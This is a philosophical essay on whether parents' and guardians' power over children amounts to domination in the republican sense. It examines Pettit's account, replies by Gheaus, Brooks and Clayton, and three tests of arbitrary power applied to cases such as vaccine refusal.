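# Whether the power of parents and guardians is domination

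## What non-domination requires and why parents are a hard case

In political philosophy, republicanism is a tradition of thought about freedom that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Its central idea is that a person is free when nobody is their master. Republicans say a person is under *domination* when someone else has arbitrary power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it, and they call the absence of domination *non-domination*.

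Non-domination is difficult to reconcile with family life. A guardian is a person or body with legal authority to decide for someone else, called the ward. Parents are by far the most common guardians. They decide where a small child lives, what the child eats and whom the child sees, and the child cannot dismiss them. If freedom means having no master, it is hard to see how a child could be free, or why kind parents would leave a child any freer than cruel ones.

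Most of the current discussion starts from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who set out the conditions of domination in *Freedom as Antipower* (1996). He first called the ideal "antipower", then renamed it "freedom as non-domination" in his book *Republicanism* (1997).

### The conditions of domination

On the 1996 account, one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

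Interference here is a more or less deliberate attempt to worsen someone's situation of choice. Force, threats, punishment and manipulation count, but accidents, bribes and rewards do not. Interference need not be wrong. If I occupy the only phone box to stop you from calling, I interfere with you even though I have every right to stand there. Refusing to help can also count, as in Pettit's example of a pharmacist who withholds an urgently needed medicine for no good reason. His most recent paper, *Domination and Subordination* (2026), has a shorter list: to interfere is to remove an option, replace it with a different one, misrepresent it, or credibly threaten any of these. Parents ordinarily do most of these things. They remove an option by putting the biscuits out of reach, replace one by attaching a penalty to an untidy bedroom, and misrepresent one by claiming that an open toy shop is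 shut.

People interfere *with impunity* when they risk no penalty and owe nobody a justification. They interfere *at will* when they can start as they please, without waiting for some independent circumstance that would entitle them to. Republicans call power of this kind arbitrary. The word misleads many readers, and Pettit now stresses that he means it descriptively, as something close to "unchecked". To call a parent's power arbitrary is therefore not to accuse the parent of caprice. (Republicans disagree about which check is suitable: public rules, control by the people under the power, or a guarantee that it serves their interests.)

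Domination can also be limited to one area of life. A husband may dominate his wife only at home, and an employer his staff only at work. Within that area, the power can be more or less arbitrary. For Pettit, domination of a choice becomes domination of a person when it reaches the basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as moving house, choosing one's company or managing one's own affairs. People have enough security in these liberties when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which Pettit calls the eyeball test.

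Under this definition, domination does not depend on how the relationship began or on whether the weaker party notices it. A slavery contract would still create a master, so consent does not prevent domination. Lack of consent does not create it either, so parents do not dominate their children merely because the children never agreed to have them. Someone who learns only afterwards that another person had such a power over them was unfree in the meantime, so a baby's ignorance does not put the baby outside the theory. It is less clear whether a baby has enough choices for anyone to interfere with.

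### The kind master and the fair judge

Republicans define freedom this way because they reject the main rival view, that people are free as long as nobody actually interferes with them. On that view, a slave whose kind or lazy master leaves him alone is free, at least while the kindness or laziness lasts. Republicans find this absurd, since the slave can do what he likes only because his master lets him. Domination "requires only that someone have the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in your affairs" (Pettit 1997, quoted in Brooks 2024, *Republican Children*). Pettit's modern example is a worker who can speak out at election time only because his employer, who could fire him for it, chooses not to.

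Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, objects that the lucky slave is no counterexample to the rival view, because no slave is ever free of actual interference. Niko Kolodny complains that republicans worry about what happens in merely possible worlds. Pettit replies by distinguishing the case where someone already in your life can interfere with you from the case where somebody may one day acquire the means to do so. You are under someone's power only in the first case, and that power is a fact about the actual world even if its holder never uses it. Kolodny's complaint has little force when applied to parents anyway, because they are plainly present, able to interfere and aware that they are able.

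Pettit allowed in 1996 that a master's goodness sometimes makes his power less dominating. A master who accepts challenge and rebuke, perhaps because he acknowledges a code of honour that others can cite against him, does not act with complete impunity, so his power is somewhat less intense. But if he is good only in the sense that his inclinations happen to be harmless, this does not reduce his domination of the people at his mercy. The same distinction applies to families. A mother who would listen if a teacher or a grandmother told her she was being unfair dominates less than an equally gentle mother who would send them away.

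On this theory, interference can also occur without domination. A judge who sends someone to prison interferes with them severely. But according to Pettit, the judge does not dominate the prisoner if constitutional constraints work as they should, a condition he acknowledges is substantial. Either officials must have no discretion, or their decisions must be open to appeal and they must face sanctions for using their discretion to do deliberate harm. If the law itself discriminates, the legislature dominates, though a judge who merely applies the law may not. Law that meets these conditions does not take away people's freedom and may be what gives it to them. Brooks notes that Pettit approvingly cites John Locke's line "Where there is no law, there is no freedom."

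A good parent resembles both the kind master and the judge but differs from each. The kind master leaves his slave alone, whereas a kind parent cannot leave a toddler alone for long, so parental power is rarely unused like the master's in the classic example. Parental power is troubling because parents mostly do not have to give reasons for what they do, as judges must in open court. The constant interference is not in itself the trouble, since judges interfere as well.

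### The Roman father and the modern parent

Republicans took their picture of the free citizen from Rome, which is also the extreme case of parental power. A Roman father's power over his children usually lasted until he died, so a grown son with children of his own could still be subject to it. The political philosopher Anca Gheaus notes in *Republican Families?* that fathers could kill or sell their children with impunity. On Brooks's reading, the passages on freedom in Roman law centre on whether a person is under the "power of another". A son with a living father fitted that description as well as a slave did, although Roman jurists counted the son as free and the slave as property.

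Gheaus (2020), in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, accepts that the Roman father's children were better off with him than with nobody, but denies that this justifies his power over them. Gheaus argues that even very bad parents are better for a child than no parents at all, and that republicans were still right to condemn the father's power of life and death.

Modern parents have lost that power, and in many countries they must send their children to school and may not hit them. But they still have a great deal of power. Gheaus lists decisions about where children live, what they eat and wear, when they rest, how they should behave, which school or church they belong to, and much of their medical care. In many jurisdictions parents may refuse a vaccination or have a son circumcised. They may dismiss a nanny whom the child loves and prevent the two from meeting again. They can also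 deceive their children fairly easily, and if a young child runs away, the state will help to bring the child back. Brooks adds choices with no single obviously right answer, such as whether to raise a child as a vegetarian or within a religion, and points out that republicans would never let one adult make these choices for another.

Gheaus concludes that, on the face of it, republicans should worry about parents' power over children as much as about masters' power over slaves. She observes that republicans have written almost nothing about parents' power.

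### Three claims that cannot all be true

The difficulty comes down to three claims.

1. Parents hold wide discretionary power over their children.
2. Such power is domination, and domination wrongs the person under it.
3. Good parents do their children no wrong by holding this power.

Anyone who has lived in a family will grant that parents have wide discretion over their children. The example of the kind master is meant to show that wide power over someone is domination even when it is used kindly. Hardly anybody thinks that a loving mother wrongs her daughter just by being in charge of her. But if she has wide power over her daughter, if such power is domination, and if domination wrongs the person subject to it, then she does wrong her.

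Pettit wrote in 1996 that parents have subjugating power over their children in the absence of "a culture of children's rights and appropriate guards against child abuse". This implies that where such guards exist, parents no longer have dominating power, however much they still decide. Whether parents dominate then depends on how good the guards are. Gheaus thinks they are poor, because they catch only the worst treatment and miss a good deal of that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination*, Pettit holds that in a state of nature, where there are no guards, caring and uncaring mothers alike dominate their children. His position is consistent but uncomfortable, since a caring mother in a state of nature cannot create the guards by herself.

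Other answers deny that such power is domination, or that domination of this kind wrongs a child. The political theorist John Ferejohn argues that benevolent parents who respond to moral reasons will not use their power arbitrarily. Gheaus objects that such parents still dominate, as a kind master does, and she is right about parents who are merely benevolent. Ferejohn's answer is stronger for parents who also let others hold them to account, but then it depends on that accountability rather than on the parents' virtue.

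Some feminist writers on care, including Eva Kittay and Marilyn Friedman, reject the idea that even a kind master dominates. They hold that power dominates only when someone abuses it or tries to. Friedman makes a strong argument that nobody could take away a carer's capacity to harm without also taking away the capacity to help, since a person who can clean a wound can also infect it. But if only abuse or attempted abuse counts, a wife who escapes her husband's temper by constant flattery is no longer dominated, which is an odd result for feminists to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests avoiding this result by asking what carers can do without risk of sanction, not what they can physically do. Laws against neglect and abuse would then reduce domination without making carers any less able to help.

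Brooks takes a similar view but puts more emphasis on who makes the rules. He argues that parental discretion is not arbitrary as long as it stays within limits that citizens control through public reasoning. On this view, a parent resembles the judge more than the master. An interest-based account of arbitrariness also narrows the claim about domination, because wide power would then dominate only if parents could use it against the child's interests and get away with it.

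A blunter way to reject the claim is to leave children out of the theory. John Stuart Mill said that his doctrine of liberty was for people "in the maturity of their faculties", and Brooks reports that Pettit admitted his conception of the citizenry does not include children. Leaving children out is a bigger problem for republicans than it was for Mill, because they present non-domination as a freedom that is equal throughout a society and as a rival to views, such as freedom as non-interference, that do apply to children.

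Gheaus weakens the claim that good parents do no wrong. She holds that some domination will remain in any upbringing worth having, and that this is regrettable but justified on the whole. She directs much of her criticism at the state, which gives parents more power than their children need them to have. On this view, a child may have a complaint even if the parent is blameless, because the complaint is about an arrangement the parent did not design. This seems to me a real difference from slavery, since a kind master can free his slave, but a parent who simply gave up all power over a two-year-old would be neglecting the child.

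### What to ask of a guardian

These answers depend on different facts, so a conclusion about one guardian may not hold for another, or for the same guardian ten years later. The questions below apply to any guardian, and they are in this order because each matters only once the one before it has some answer.

1. **Can the ward complain?** If leaving children out of the theory is correct, a ward's immaturity or incapacity may mean that nobody can dominate them, and the inquiry stops here.
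2. **What must the power serve?** The ward's good is the obvious answer, but parents also claim a stake of their own, for instance in passing on a religion.
3. **Who sets its limits?** A guardian who sets them alone is in the position of the kind master, whatever the limits are.
4. **Do the limits work in practice?** Pettit's large condition on judges holds for guardians as well, and most of what guardians do happens behind a closed door.
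5. **Could the power be smaller, or could several people share it?** Even a power with a proper purpose and working limits may be wider than the ward needs, or may sit with one person when it could sit with three.

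## Whether a child's immaturity removes the complaint

If the theory of domination doesn't apply to children, a parent's power over them may still be cruel or unwise, but nobody can object to it as domination. The argument for excluding them is that freedom matters to people who can run their own lives, and young children cannot. Gheaus describes a variant based on consent, which holds that because a toddler can neither authorise interference nor refuse to, it makes little sense to complain that a parent interferes without authority.

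### Theories of liberty that leave children out

Mill denies children the right to run their own lives, but he does not hand them over to their parents. In the passage that Brooks quotes, he goes on to say that people who still need care must be protected against their own actions as well as against injury from outside. Mill is concerned with harm, whereas a republican also wants to know whether anyone could harm the child with impunity.

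A more serious argument for exclusion is that decisions about a child's life are not the child's to make. On Pettit's 1996 definition, one person dominates another in choices that the other is in a position to make. He later added that the basic liberties cover only choices people can exercise, and Brooks considers how this might apply to children. The legal theorist Malcolm Thorburn, whom Brooks quotes, holds that decisions about how a child lives are not up to the child. If he is right, a mother who picks her son's school does not interfere with his choice of school, because he had no such choice to make.

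This argument would also imply that someone who owns a baby as a slave does not dominate her. The baby cannot choose where to live, so her owner takes no such choice from her. Yet even if the law obliged him to free her at eighteen, so that her adult life was not at stake, he could still starve or sell her without answering to anyone, and no republican would deny that he was her master. The complaint against him therefore cannot depend on her having choices of her own. The philosopher Victoria Costa, quoted by Gheaus, explains that autonomy is a capacity that a person has and uses, whereas non-domination is the absence of a certain relationship with other people. A baby can therefore be dominated even if she lacks the capacity for autonomy.

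Gheaus therefore holds that children can be dominated, and she reports that the republican theorist Frank Lovett agrees. She also argues that immaturity makes power over a child harder to justify. Consent helps justify power among adults, but small children cannot give it, so power over them has to be justified entirely by their interests.

If a baby's complaint is about power over her interests rather than her choices, as Gheaus's answer implies, it is less obviously a complaint about freedom. Gheaus accepts this. She leaves open whether non-domination is a kind of freedom and argues that domination is objectionable either way.

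### Pettit's "special position"

Pettit writes about children at most length in *Republicanism*. He thinks that the state and society must treat children, and possibly some other groups, as a special case. Children cannot have the same opportunities as adults, because they need education and discipline to enjoy non-domination when they grow up. But they should have as much protection against arbitrary power as anybody else. He requires parents and teachers to seek to advance the child's relevant interests, and to do so by "non-idiosyncratic lights", meaning standard ideas of what is good for children rather than private theories.

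Brooks takes this to mean that Pettit permits the domination of children, within limits, and he calls the result a "child justice gap". But Brooks leaves out the end of the sentence he relies on, which Wu (2016) quotes in full in *Republican Freedom Against Pluralism*. Pettit ends it by concluding that such interference "would not constitute a form of domination". So he is claiming that parents who keep to the two constraints do not dominate their children at all, rather than making an exception for children. This claim is plausible only if somebody holds parents to the constraints, since a parent who merely happens to keep to them is in the position of the kind master.

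The other passage is Pettit's remark, in *Just Freedom* (2014), that his conception of the citizenry does not include children. Brooks quotes it without its context and infers that republicanism may not apply to everyone. But a citizenry is usually the body of people who share political control, so Pettit may only mean that children do not share it. Someone can deny children the vote and still insist that the law protect them from domination. This reading also fits what Pettit wrote in *Republicanism*.

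Even on the milder reading, children are in a weak position. Cohen points out in *Neither Seen nor Heard* that political rights allow people to protect their civil and social freedoms. Children cannot vote, so they depend on adults to protect theirs, and many of those adults are parents with an interest in keeping their own powers. Pettit's 2026 list of typical cases of domination includes spouses, employers, corporations and prison wardens but not parents, which may be telling, although he says that the list is incomplete.

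### The developing-agent defence

Most defenders of parental power include children in the theory. They see the child as a developing agent who does not yet have an adult's capacity for self-government but is acquiring it. The law professor Dailey similarly describes children as "developing democratic citizens in their own right".

The classic source for the defence based on children's immaturity is the sixth chapter of John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Earlier writers had defended absolute paternal power, some on the ground that parents create their children. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents*, the French jurist Jean Bodin trusted natural affection to keep fathers from abusing this power. Locke held instead that children are not born in a state of full equality, though they are born to it, and that parents have "a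 sort of rule and jurisdiction" over them only for a time. Pettit has added to this defence.

1. A young child cannot yet judge well enough to govern herself, so somebody has to judge for her.
2. Her parents owe her care, and their power comes from this duty. Locke concludes that a father who stops caring for his child loses his power, and that a foster father who takes over the care gains it.
3. Care includes preparing her to govern herself. Parents may therefore make her go to school even if she would rather not, because she will need an education to be free as an adult.
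4. As her judgement improves, her parents' power must shrink.
5. When she reaches maturity, it ends. Locke compares it to swaddling clothes, which loosen as the child grows and finally drop off.

In *Not Just Deserts* (1990), a book about criminal justice that uses child-rearing as an illustration, John Braithwaite and Pettit make a proposal that fits the fourth step. They advise parents to bind themselves by a rule that gives the child a sense of independence. The child must know that "in a certain domain, however limited, he has more-or-less unconditional sovereignty". For example, a girl who may choose her own bedtime story needs to know that her father will not overrule her, even if she picks the same one every night. On the developing-agent view, this domain should widen as she grows, from stories to clothes to friends, until it covers everything an adult decides.

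But the father makes the rule himself and can drop it. A slave whose owner resolved to let him do as he likes on Sundays would still have his Sundays only by permission. The child's sovereignty is secure only if somebody else can hold the father to his rule, and nothing about the child's development guarantees that.

The defence does not remove the child's complaint. It sets conditions under which parents can answer it, and a parent can fail to meet them. A father who stops his daughter from learning to read cannot appeal to her immaturity, because he is prolonging it. A father who still chooses all his daughter's friends when she is seventeen cannot appeal to it either.

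### Brooks on temporary exclusion

Brooks wants to reach the stronger conclusion that children under proper parental authority are not dominated at all. The obstacle is Pettit's idea of discursive control, the standing of people who can take part as equals in the public reasoning that justifies interference with them. This standing requires the ability to reason with others and access to others who will listen. Small children have neither, so other people make all the rules about their upbringing.

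Brooks replies that nobody takes part in every public discussion. An adult who knows nothing about aviation can live under air-safety rules without being dominated, as long as the discussion is open to citizens generally. He admits that it is harder to justify excluding a whole class of people from all such discussions. His justification is partly that public reasoning also limits what parents may do, and partly that children's exclusion is temporary. Nearly all of them will grow up, and they can then help revise the rules they grew up under, which will apply to their own children.

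The comparison with the adult who knows nothing about aviation does not help much. As Brooks himself reports, Pettit holds that a person need not belong to every group that reasons together, because belonging to any one is enough for others to recognise them as able to reason. The adult meets this standard somewhere, such as at work or in a tenants' meeting, but a toddler does not meet it anywhere.

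Gaining a say over the rules later does not undo an earlier subjection either. A woman of thirty can vote to change what parents may do to six-year-olds, but she cannot change what her own parents were able to do when she was six. A servant bound to a master for seven years will also go free on a set date, and republicans would not conclude that he has no master until then. Kolodny, whose rival theory Pettit discusses, allows that an inequality of power is less objectionable when it is brief, limited in scope or easy to escape. But parental power lasts eighteen years in most countries and covers nearly everything a child does, and the child cannot leave.

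The temporary-exclusion argument does support equality between whole lives. Everyone is a child first, so excluding children from politics does not create a permanent lower class, the way excluding women does. This is a good reply to the charge that republicans treat children as second-class citizens, but it does not answer the charge that somebody dominates them while they are young.

Brooks also models parenthood on restorative justice, in which an offender meets the victim and they agree on how to make amends. Pettit regards this as interference without domination, and Brooks thinks raising children can be too. But an offender can refuse the proposed agreement and go to court, while a child has no comparable way to refuse an upbringing.

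### Four children

The developing-agent defence justifies parents' power partly by what the child needs now and partly by the adult she will become. Comparing children with different prospects helps show how much the defence depends on each justification.

Gheaus distinguishes a child's *well-being interests* from the child's *respect interests*. Well-being interests include safety, food, health care, education and close relationships. Respect interests concern the child's standing as someone capable of autonomy. They include an interest in getting the means to become autonomous and an interest in deciding, now, the matters for which the child is already mature enough.

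The defence works best for a four-year-old. She cannot manage her own diet, money or medicine, and if her parents did not decide these things, somebody else would have to. Her protests do not count for much by themselves, as when the child in Gheaus's example wants a fifth ice cream at the end of a meal. But the defence covers only powers that serve the child's care or development, so it does not cover, for instance, a power to refuse a treatment that would plainly benefit her. She still has a complaint against that power even though she cannot make it herself. Pettit points out that a complaint about domination need not have a culprit, and that it may be addressed to a state that could put things right and has not.

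The first step of the defence no longer holds in many matters for a fifteen-year-old. She can judge whom to befriend and whether to believe in God, perhaps as well as she will at twenty. Brooks's argument still applies to her, because her exclusion from public life will end in three years, but that does not explain why her parents should be able to forbid a friendship today. If they could forbid it at will and refrain only because they are easy-going, they closely resemble the kind master.

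One answer is that the law has to draw a line somewhere. *The status of child citizens* traces this answer to a dilemma. Only a difference in capacities could justify giving adults and children different status, but a society that ranked people by their capacities would give up political equality. The threshold view therefore gives everybody above a set age of competence the same status, however able they are. This is a sensible way to allocate votes, but a weaker argument for a parent's control over a fifteen-year-old's daily life, since the law could set several thresholds and let her decide some matters years before others. Gheaus similarly proposes judging power by the child's objective interests where the child is not yet competent, and by the interests the child herself avows where she has become competent.

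Pettit justifies discipline by the non-domination that children will enjoy "when they become adults", but a child who will die at twelve will never become one. Her exclusion from public reasoning will last her whole life. If the prospect of adulthood were what kept parental power from being domination, it would follow that her parents dominate her and a healthy child's parents do not dominate their child, which is hard to believe if both families behave identically and nobody has yet diagnosed the illness.

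A defender could reply that reasonable expectations matter, not outcomes. Her parents' position would then change on the day of the diagnosis, and some of it should. They would have little reason to make her practise long division, and more reason to let her choose how to spend her time. But they would have as much reason as before to keep her out of traffic and make sure she takes her medicine. The core of their authority therefore rests on her present needs, and her claim to decide what she is mature enough to decide does not depend on living to eighteen.

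Finally, some children will never become autonomous, perhaps because of a severe intellectual disability. Locke thought that people who never acquire the use of reason remain under their parents' government for life. Brooks is right that "virtually all" children outgrow their exclusion, but these children do not. If a child's complaint depended on future autonomy, these children would have no complaint, and their guardians could treat them as they pleased. This is the worst result any version of the defence could have, because these children will need protection from their guardians for longest.

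Costa's distinction avoids it. A child who will never govern herself can still be under somebody's unchecked power, and she has interests that such power can damage. The fourth step can apply to her too, up to a point. She may learn to choose her clothes and her company even if she never learns to manage money, and her guardians should leave those choices to her. (Adults who will not regain capacity raise the same problem.)

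These last two cases suggest that the developing-agent defence explains why an ordinary child's parents must prepare her for freedom and give up power as she grows. It does not explain why a child is entitled to protection from unchecked power, because children who will never be free are entitled to it too.

### The complaint of the later adult

Most children grow up and can then speak for themselves. The political philosopher Matthew Clayton thinks this limits what parents may do, even when they mean well. Some limits on well-meaning parents are uncontroversial. *Anti-perfectionist childrearing* (Clayton 2013) gives the example of a parent who takes a child for an instructive walk in the woods, knowing that it will release hundreds of wasps on people nearby. If the harm to those people is disproportionate, the parent may not take the walk.

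According to Gheaus, Clayton argues in *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006) that parents have a duty to teach their children about moral rights and duties, but may not deliberately enrol them in a controversial view of the good life, such as a particular religion. A child who later rejects the religion can object that her parents made her live by it and used her to express their own values. Clayton supports this by comparing parents to the state. People do not choose to enter either relationship, both involve coercion, and both shape a person's life deeply. Many liberals think these features make it wrong for a state to impose a religion on its citizens, so they need to explain why parents may impose one on their children.

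Clayton objects to something that parents do, whereas a republican objects to a power that they hold, whether or not they use it. Gheaus does not commit herself to Clayton's claim, but she says that if it is right, parents who coerce or manipulate a child into a particular way of life dominate the child, at least where the child's well-being does not require it.

In *What Parents May Teach their Children*, Franklin-Hall (2019) rejects the limit, arguing that parents cannot realistically foster a sense of justice without embedding it in some wider doctrine about how to live. This seems right about many families, where children learn honesty and charity as part of a religion. But his argument shows at most that parents may teach a doctrine, not that they may keep the child away from people who believe something else. In *A puzzle of liberal childrearing*, on Justice Everywhere, Gheaus recalls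 growing up in Romania with a neighbour and a grandmother who took her to churches of different denominations, a teacher who presented each religion sympathetically, and plenty of atheists. Hardly anyone required her to adopt their view.

A more common reply to Clayton is that adults usually endorse how their parents raised them. A woman who grew up Catholic and is still devout at forty does not feel wronged. If the complaint belongs to the adult the child becomes, and most such adults do not make it, then most religious upbringings seem to wrong nobody.

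An adult's approval of her upbringing is weak evidence that it was fair, because the upbringing helped to form her judgement. Gheaus observes that the people at the centre of a childhood largely determine what the adult will find valuable. We would therefore expect her to endorse a fair upbringing, but also a thorough indoctrination. Rejection is not conclusive either. If she abandons her parents' faith because she married an atheist, that does not show that they had too much power over her.

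Clayton's argument also doesn't cover a child who dies at twelve or one who never becomes autonomous, since neither will be an adult who can look back and object. Any principle that protects these children from religious coercion must therefore apply to them as children.

Republicans need not rely on what the child later thinks as an adult, because they hold that domination does not depend on whether anyone notices or resents it. A devout woman of forty can be grateful to her parents and still ask whether, when she was eight, they could have taken her out of school or cut her off from her grandmother without answering to anyone.

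## Tying a guardian's power to the ward's interests

Accountability alone does not make a guardian's power safe. A father could answer to a strict court that checks only whether he has obeyed a law requiring girls to leave school at age ten. Whether his power is arbitrary also depends on the standard the court applies. Republican theorists have proposed three standards, mostly with adult citizens in mind, and these give different results when the person under the power is too young to agree to it.

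### Three tests of arbitrary power

Under the first of them, the rules test, power is arbitrary unless known rules bind the person who holds it. Lovett, in *What counts as arbitrary power?*, presents a conception of this kind as a departure from what most republicans think. According to his entry *Republicanism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, power is not arbitrary to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals reliably control it and everyone concerned knows what they are. The control has to be robust enough to survive a change of circumstances, but it can leave room for judgement. For example, the United States Congress gives wide discretion to the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, and this makes nobody less free as long as the bank must answer to a shared understanding of its goals and the means it may use.

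On the control test, which is Pettit's later position, power is arbitrary unless the people under it control it. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses her a drink, he is interfering with her, but on her own instructions. More generally, Pettit holds that an obstacle does not reduce your freedom of choice if it is subject to your will.

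On the interest test, power is arbitrary unless something forces its holder to track the interests of the people under it. *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination* (Blunt, 2015) attributes this view to Pettit and most republicans. *What is arbitrary power?* (Arnold and Harris, 2017) defends it against the other two tests and concludes that Pettit "got it right the first time".

Lovett disputes part of that history, arguing that Pettit never meant to define arbitrary power as unjust power, though a few early passages may have given that impression. The dispute matters less for children, because Pettit's constraints on parents and teachers refer to the child's interests, whatever he thought about power over citizens.

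### Why rules and control fit children badly

Arnold and Harris challenge the rules test with a rule that reads "expel minority students". If everyone knows the rule and officials cannot depart from it, the officials' power over the students is not arbitrary on the rules test, because they have no choice about what to do. A defender can reply that the rule is unjust for some other reason, since non-domination is only one value among several. But most republicans treat non-domination as the core of justice, so Arnold and Harris answer that saying a rule eliminates domination is high praise, which this rule does not deserve.

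Slavery raises the same difficulty. Blunt proposes to check any account of domination against slavery, because republicans agree about that case. If a published code listed what owners may do to their slaves, and courts enforced every line, the code would constrain owners and leave slaves better off than they would be without it. But if the code allowed owners to sell children away from their mothers, perfect enforcement would not protect those children from being sold.

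Gheaus has another reason for setting aside both rules and control for children, and she credits it to the philosopher Colin Macleod. Children lack the moral authority to settle public procedures or to control the power others have over them, so an account of arbitrariness that depends on their doing either cannot apply to them.

This is a strong argument against the control test. A father who locks the biscuits away from his three-year-old is not in Bob's position, because she never gave him the key. Perhaps somebody else, such as a social worker, could control the father's power for her. But we would then have to explain why the social worker's control counts as the child's own, and the only plausible explanation is that the social worker has to act for the child's good. For a small child, the control test therefore becomes the interest test, applied to whoever controls the father's power.

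The argument is weaker against the rules test. A rule can protect a baby who did not help write it and does not know it exists, as long as doctors and neighbours know it and somebody acts when her parents break it. But, as Arnold and Harris found, the rule protects her only if its content is good for her. The rules test allows a shared goal to count as a constraint, so a law that effectively held parents to their child's welfare would satisfy both it and the interest test. The two tests give different results for guardians whom the law holds strictly to something other than the ward's welfare.

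Having control can also be useful to some children. *Freedom as Non-Domination, Standards and the Negotiated Curriculum* considers how teachers, pupils and others might argue over what schools teach. It accepts that children have some capacity to deliberate, though not as the equals of adults. A pupil of fourteen can give reasons for dropping a subject, and a school can be obliged to hear them. Gheaus allows for this by counting a child's growing claim to make decisions as one of the child's interests.

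### What counts as serving a child

The relevant interests are the well-being and respect interests that Gheaus distinguishes. Respect interests include a child's interest in deciding what she is mature enough to decide, so the interest test covers more than welfare. A mother who reads her fourteen-year-old's diary every night may keep her a little safer, but she also denies the girl privacy she has a claim to.

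Gheaus thinks children have a right to adequate care, not to the best care that anyone could give. A father who is too tired to teach his son to swim does the boy no wrong. But she denies that parents have a right to prevent other people, or the child himself, from benefiting the child. If an uncle offers to teach the boy and the father forbids it because he dislikes the uncle, the boy's interests do not support the father's use of his power.

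Her central claim is that adults' power over children is dominating if it cannot be *fully* justified by the children's own well-being and respect interests. Full justification is a demanding standard. As the case of the Roman father showed, it is not enough that the child would be worse off with nobody in charge. The power has to be compared with narrower powers that would let the parent give the same care.

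A child's interests can justify giving her parents a power even though nothing forces them to use it in her interests. Gheaus's example is that children need long, close relationships with the people who raise them, and this closeness would not survive if parents were constantly monitored or constantly censored themselves. So parents must be able to make many decisions unobserved, including some bad ones that nobody will ever correct. Gheaus accepts this domination with regret. It is domination because parents could use the power against the child with impunity.

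Someone judging a guardian therefore has to ask whether the ward's interests justify anybody having this power, and what would happen if the guardian used it against the ward. If the ward's interests don't justify the power, nobody should have it. If they do, but nothing would happen if the guardian misused it, there is reason to look for checks that preserve what makes the power valuable.

### Parents' own interests

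Parents also want things for themselves from raising children, such as company or someone to carry on a language or faith. Many liberal philosophers give these wants some weight. Gheaus reports that most of them grant a right to rear children only to adults who would do it adequately, which takes much more than avoiding abuse and neglect. Among those adults, they let an interest in being a parent help decide who becomes one.

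In *Family Values* (2014), Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift give the best-known argument for counting adults' interests, as well as children's, in justifying the parental role. They argue that raising a child is a distinctive kind of intimate relationship, with someone who depends on you and whose future you are responsible for, and that friendship or marriage cannot replace it. They think many adults' lives would lack something important without it. They are stricter about what parents may do in that role, and deny that the value of the relationship entitles parents to shape a child however they like.

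Gheaus thinks republicans cannot accept even this much of a trade-off. She grants that people who are equally able to threaten each other may each hold some power for their own sake, as citizens perhaps do when they vote. But a small child has no comparable power over her parents, so their power over her must be justified by how it benefits her.

The liberal view closest to hers is Peter Vallentyne's. He gives the right to rear a child to the willing person whose having it would be best for the child. If two people would be equally good for the child, he allows the right to go to the one who would benefit more from being a parent. Gheaus objects to this tie-break too, because she thinks any parent's power is dominating to some degree and an adult's gain should carry no weight in assigning it. This seems too strict. If the two candidates would be equally good for the child and would have the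 same powers, choosing the one who would benefit more is no worse for the child than tossing a coin. Republicans should object instead to letting an adult's interests make the power *wider*.

The demand for the best available parent is alarming if taken literally, since someone better qualified could probably be found for most babies. Gheaus sees in it a case for licensing parents but doubts that licensing is feasible. Experts do not agree for long about what good parenting is, so nobody has a reliable test. Removing children from the parents they already have could also destroy relationships that matter greatly to them. This potential harm to the child explains, without appeal to the mother's interests, why an ordinary mother should keep her child when a more gifted stranger offers to take over.

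Parents' tastes enter daily life in much the same indirect way. Suppose a couple take their five-year-old walking on Sundays because they love walking, although she would get more out of swimming. Two adults could agree to take turns, but she is too young for that sort of bargain, so her parents decide for everyone. Gheaus thinks this need not be domination if the child does not lose out overall, because sharing a life with people who have tastes of their own is part of what makes the family close. The same reasoning covers the language spoken at dinner and, up to a point, going to church together. It supports parents' power only as far as the child's interest in that shared life extends, so it cannot support a power to keep her from being vaccinated.

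### Four parental powers

The table below compares the tests using the case of a seven-year-old girl whose country's law forbids neglect and makes school compulsory but leaves the four decisions listed to her parents, with no appeal. Each verdict applies to the power itself, however the parents use it.

| Parents' power | Rules test | Control test | Interest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting her bedtime | Arbitrary, short of neglect | Arbitrary | Slightly arbitrary |
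| Refusing a recommended vaccine | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| Choosing a religious school | Partly arbitrary | Arbitrary | Partly arbitrary, and disputed |
| Ending contact with her grandmother | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary, though a narrower power need not be |

The control column is the same in every row because a seven-year-old girl controls none of these decisions. She can plead, but her parents do not have to listen. The control test is therefore little help in deciding which parental powers to cut back, since it gives no more reason to worry about the vaccine than about the bedtime.

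A young child's parents may choose any bedtime that does not amount to neglect. They may have a house rule, but they can drop it tomorrow, so on the rules test nearly all of their power is arbitrary. Yet a law on bedtimes would help nobody, because the person looking after her is best placed to see that she is overtired. Gheaus thinks it good for children that the people who look after them make such judgements. On the interest test, some of the power is still arbitrary, since her parents could send her to bed early just to have a quiet evening and nobody would stop them, but she would lose very little. The verdict would be harsher if she were fifteen, because by then her bedtime is largely hers to decide.

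**The vaccine.** The law in this country names the people who decide without limiting what they may decide, so the power fails the rules test. Now suppose that the law instead ordered parents of certain listed faiths to refuse. Known rules would then bind those parents completely, and their daughter would be exactly as exposed to measles as before. That is the weakness of the rules test in a family setting. On the interest test the power is arbitrary because a child gains nothing from somebody's being able to refuse a vaccine that would benefit her. A child with a dangerous allergy does need to be spared it, but an exemption from a doctor would be enough. What supports the wider power is the parents' liberty. (Whether the state should compel vaccination is a further question, since fines and forced appointments can hurt a child too.)

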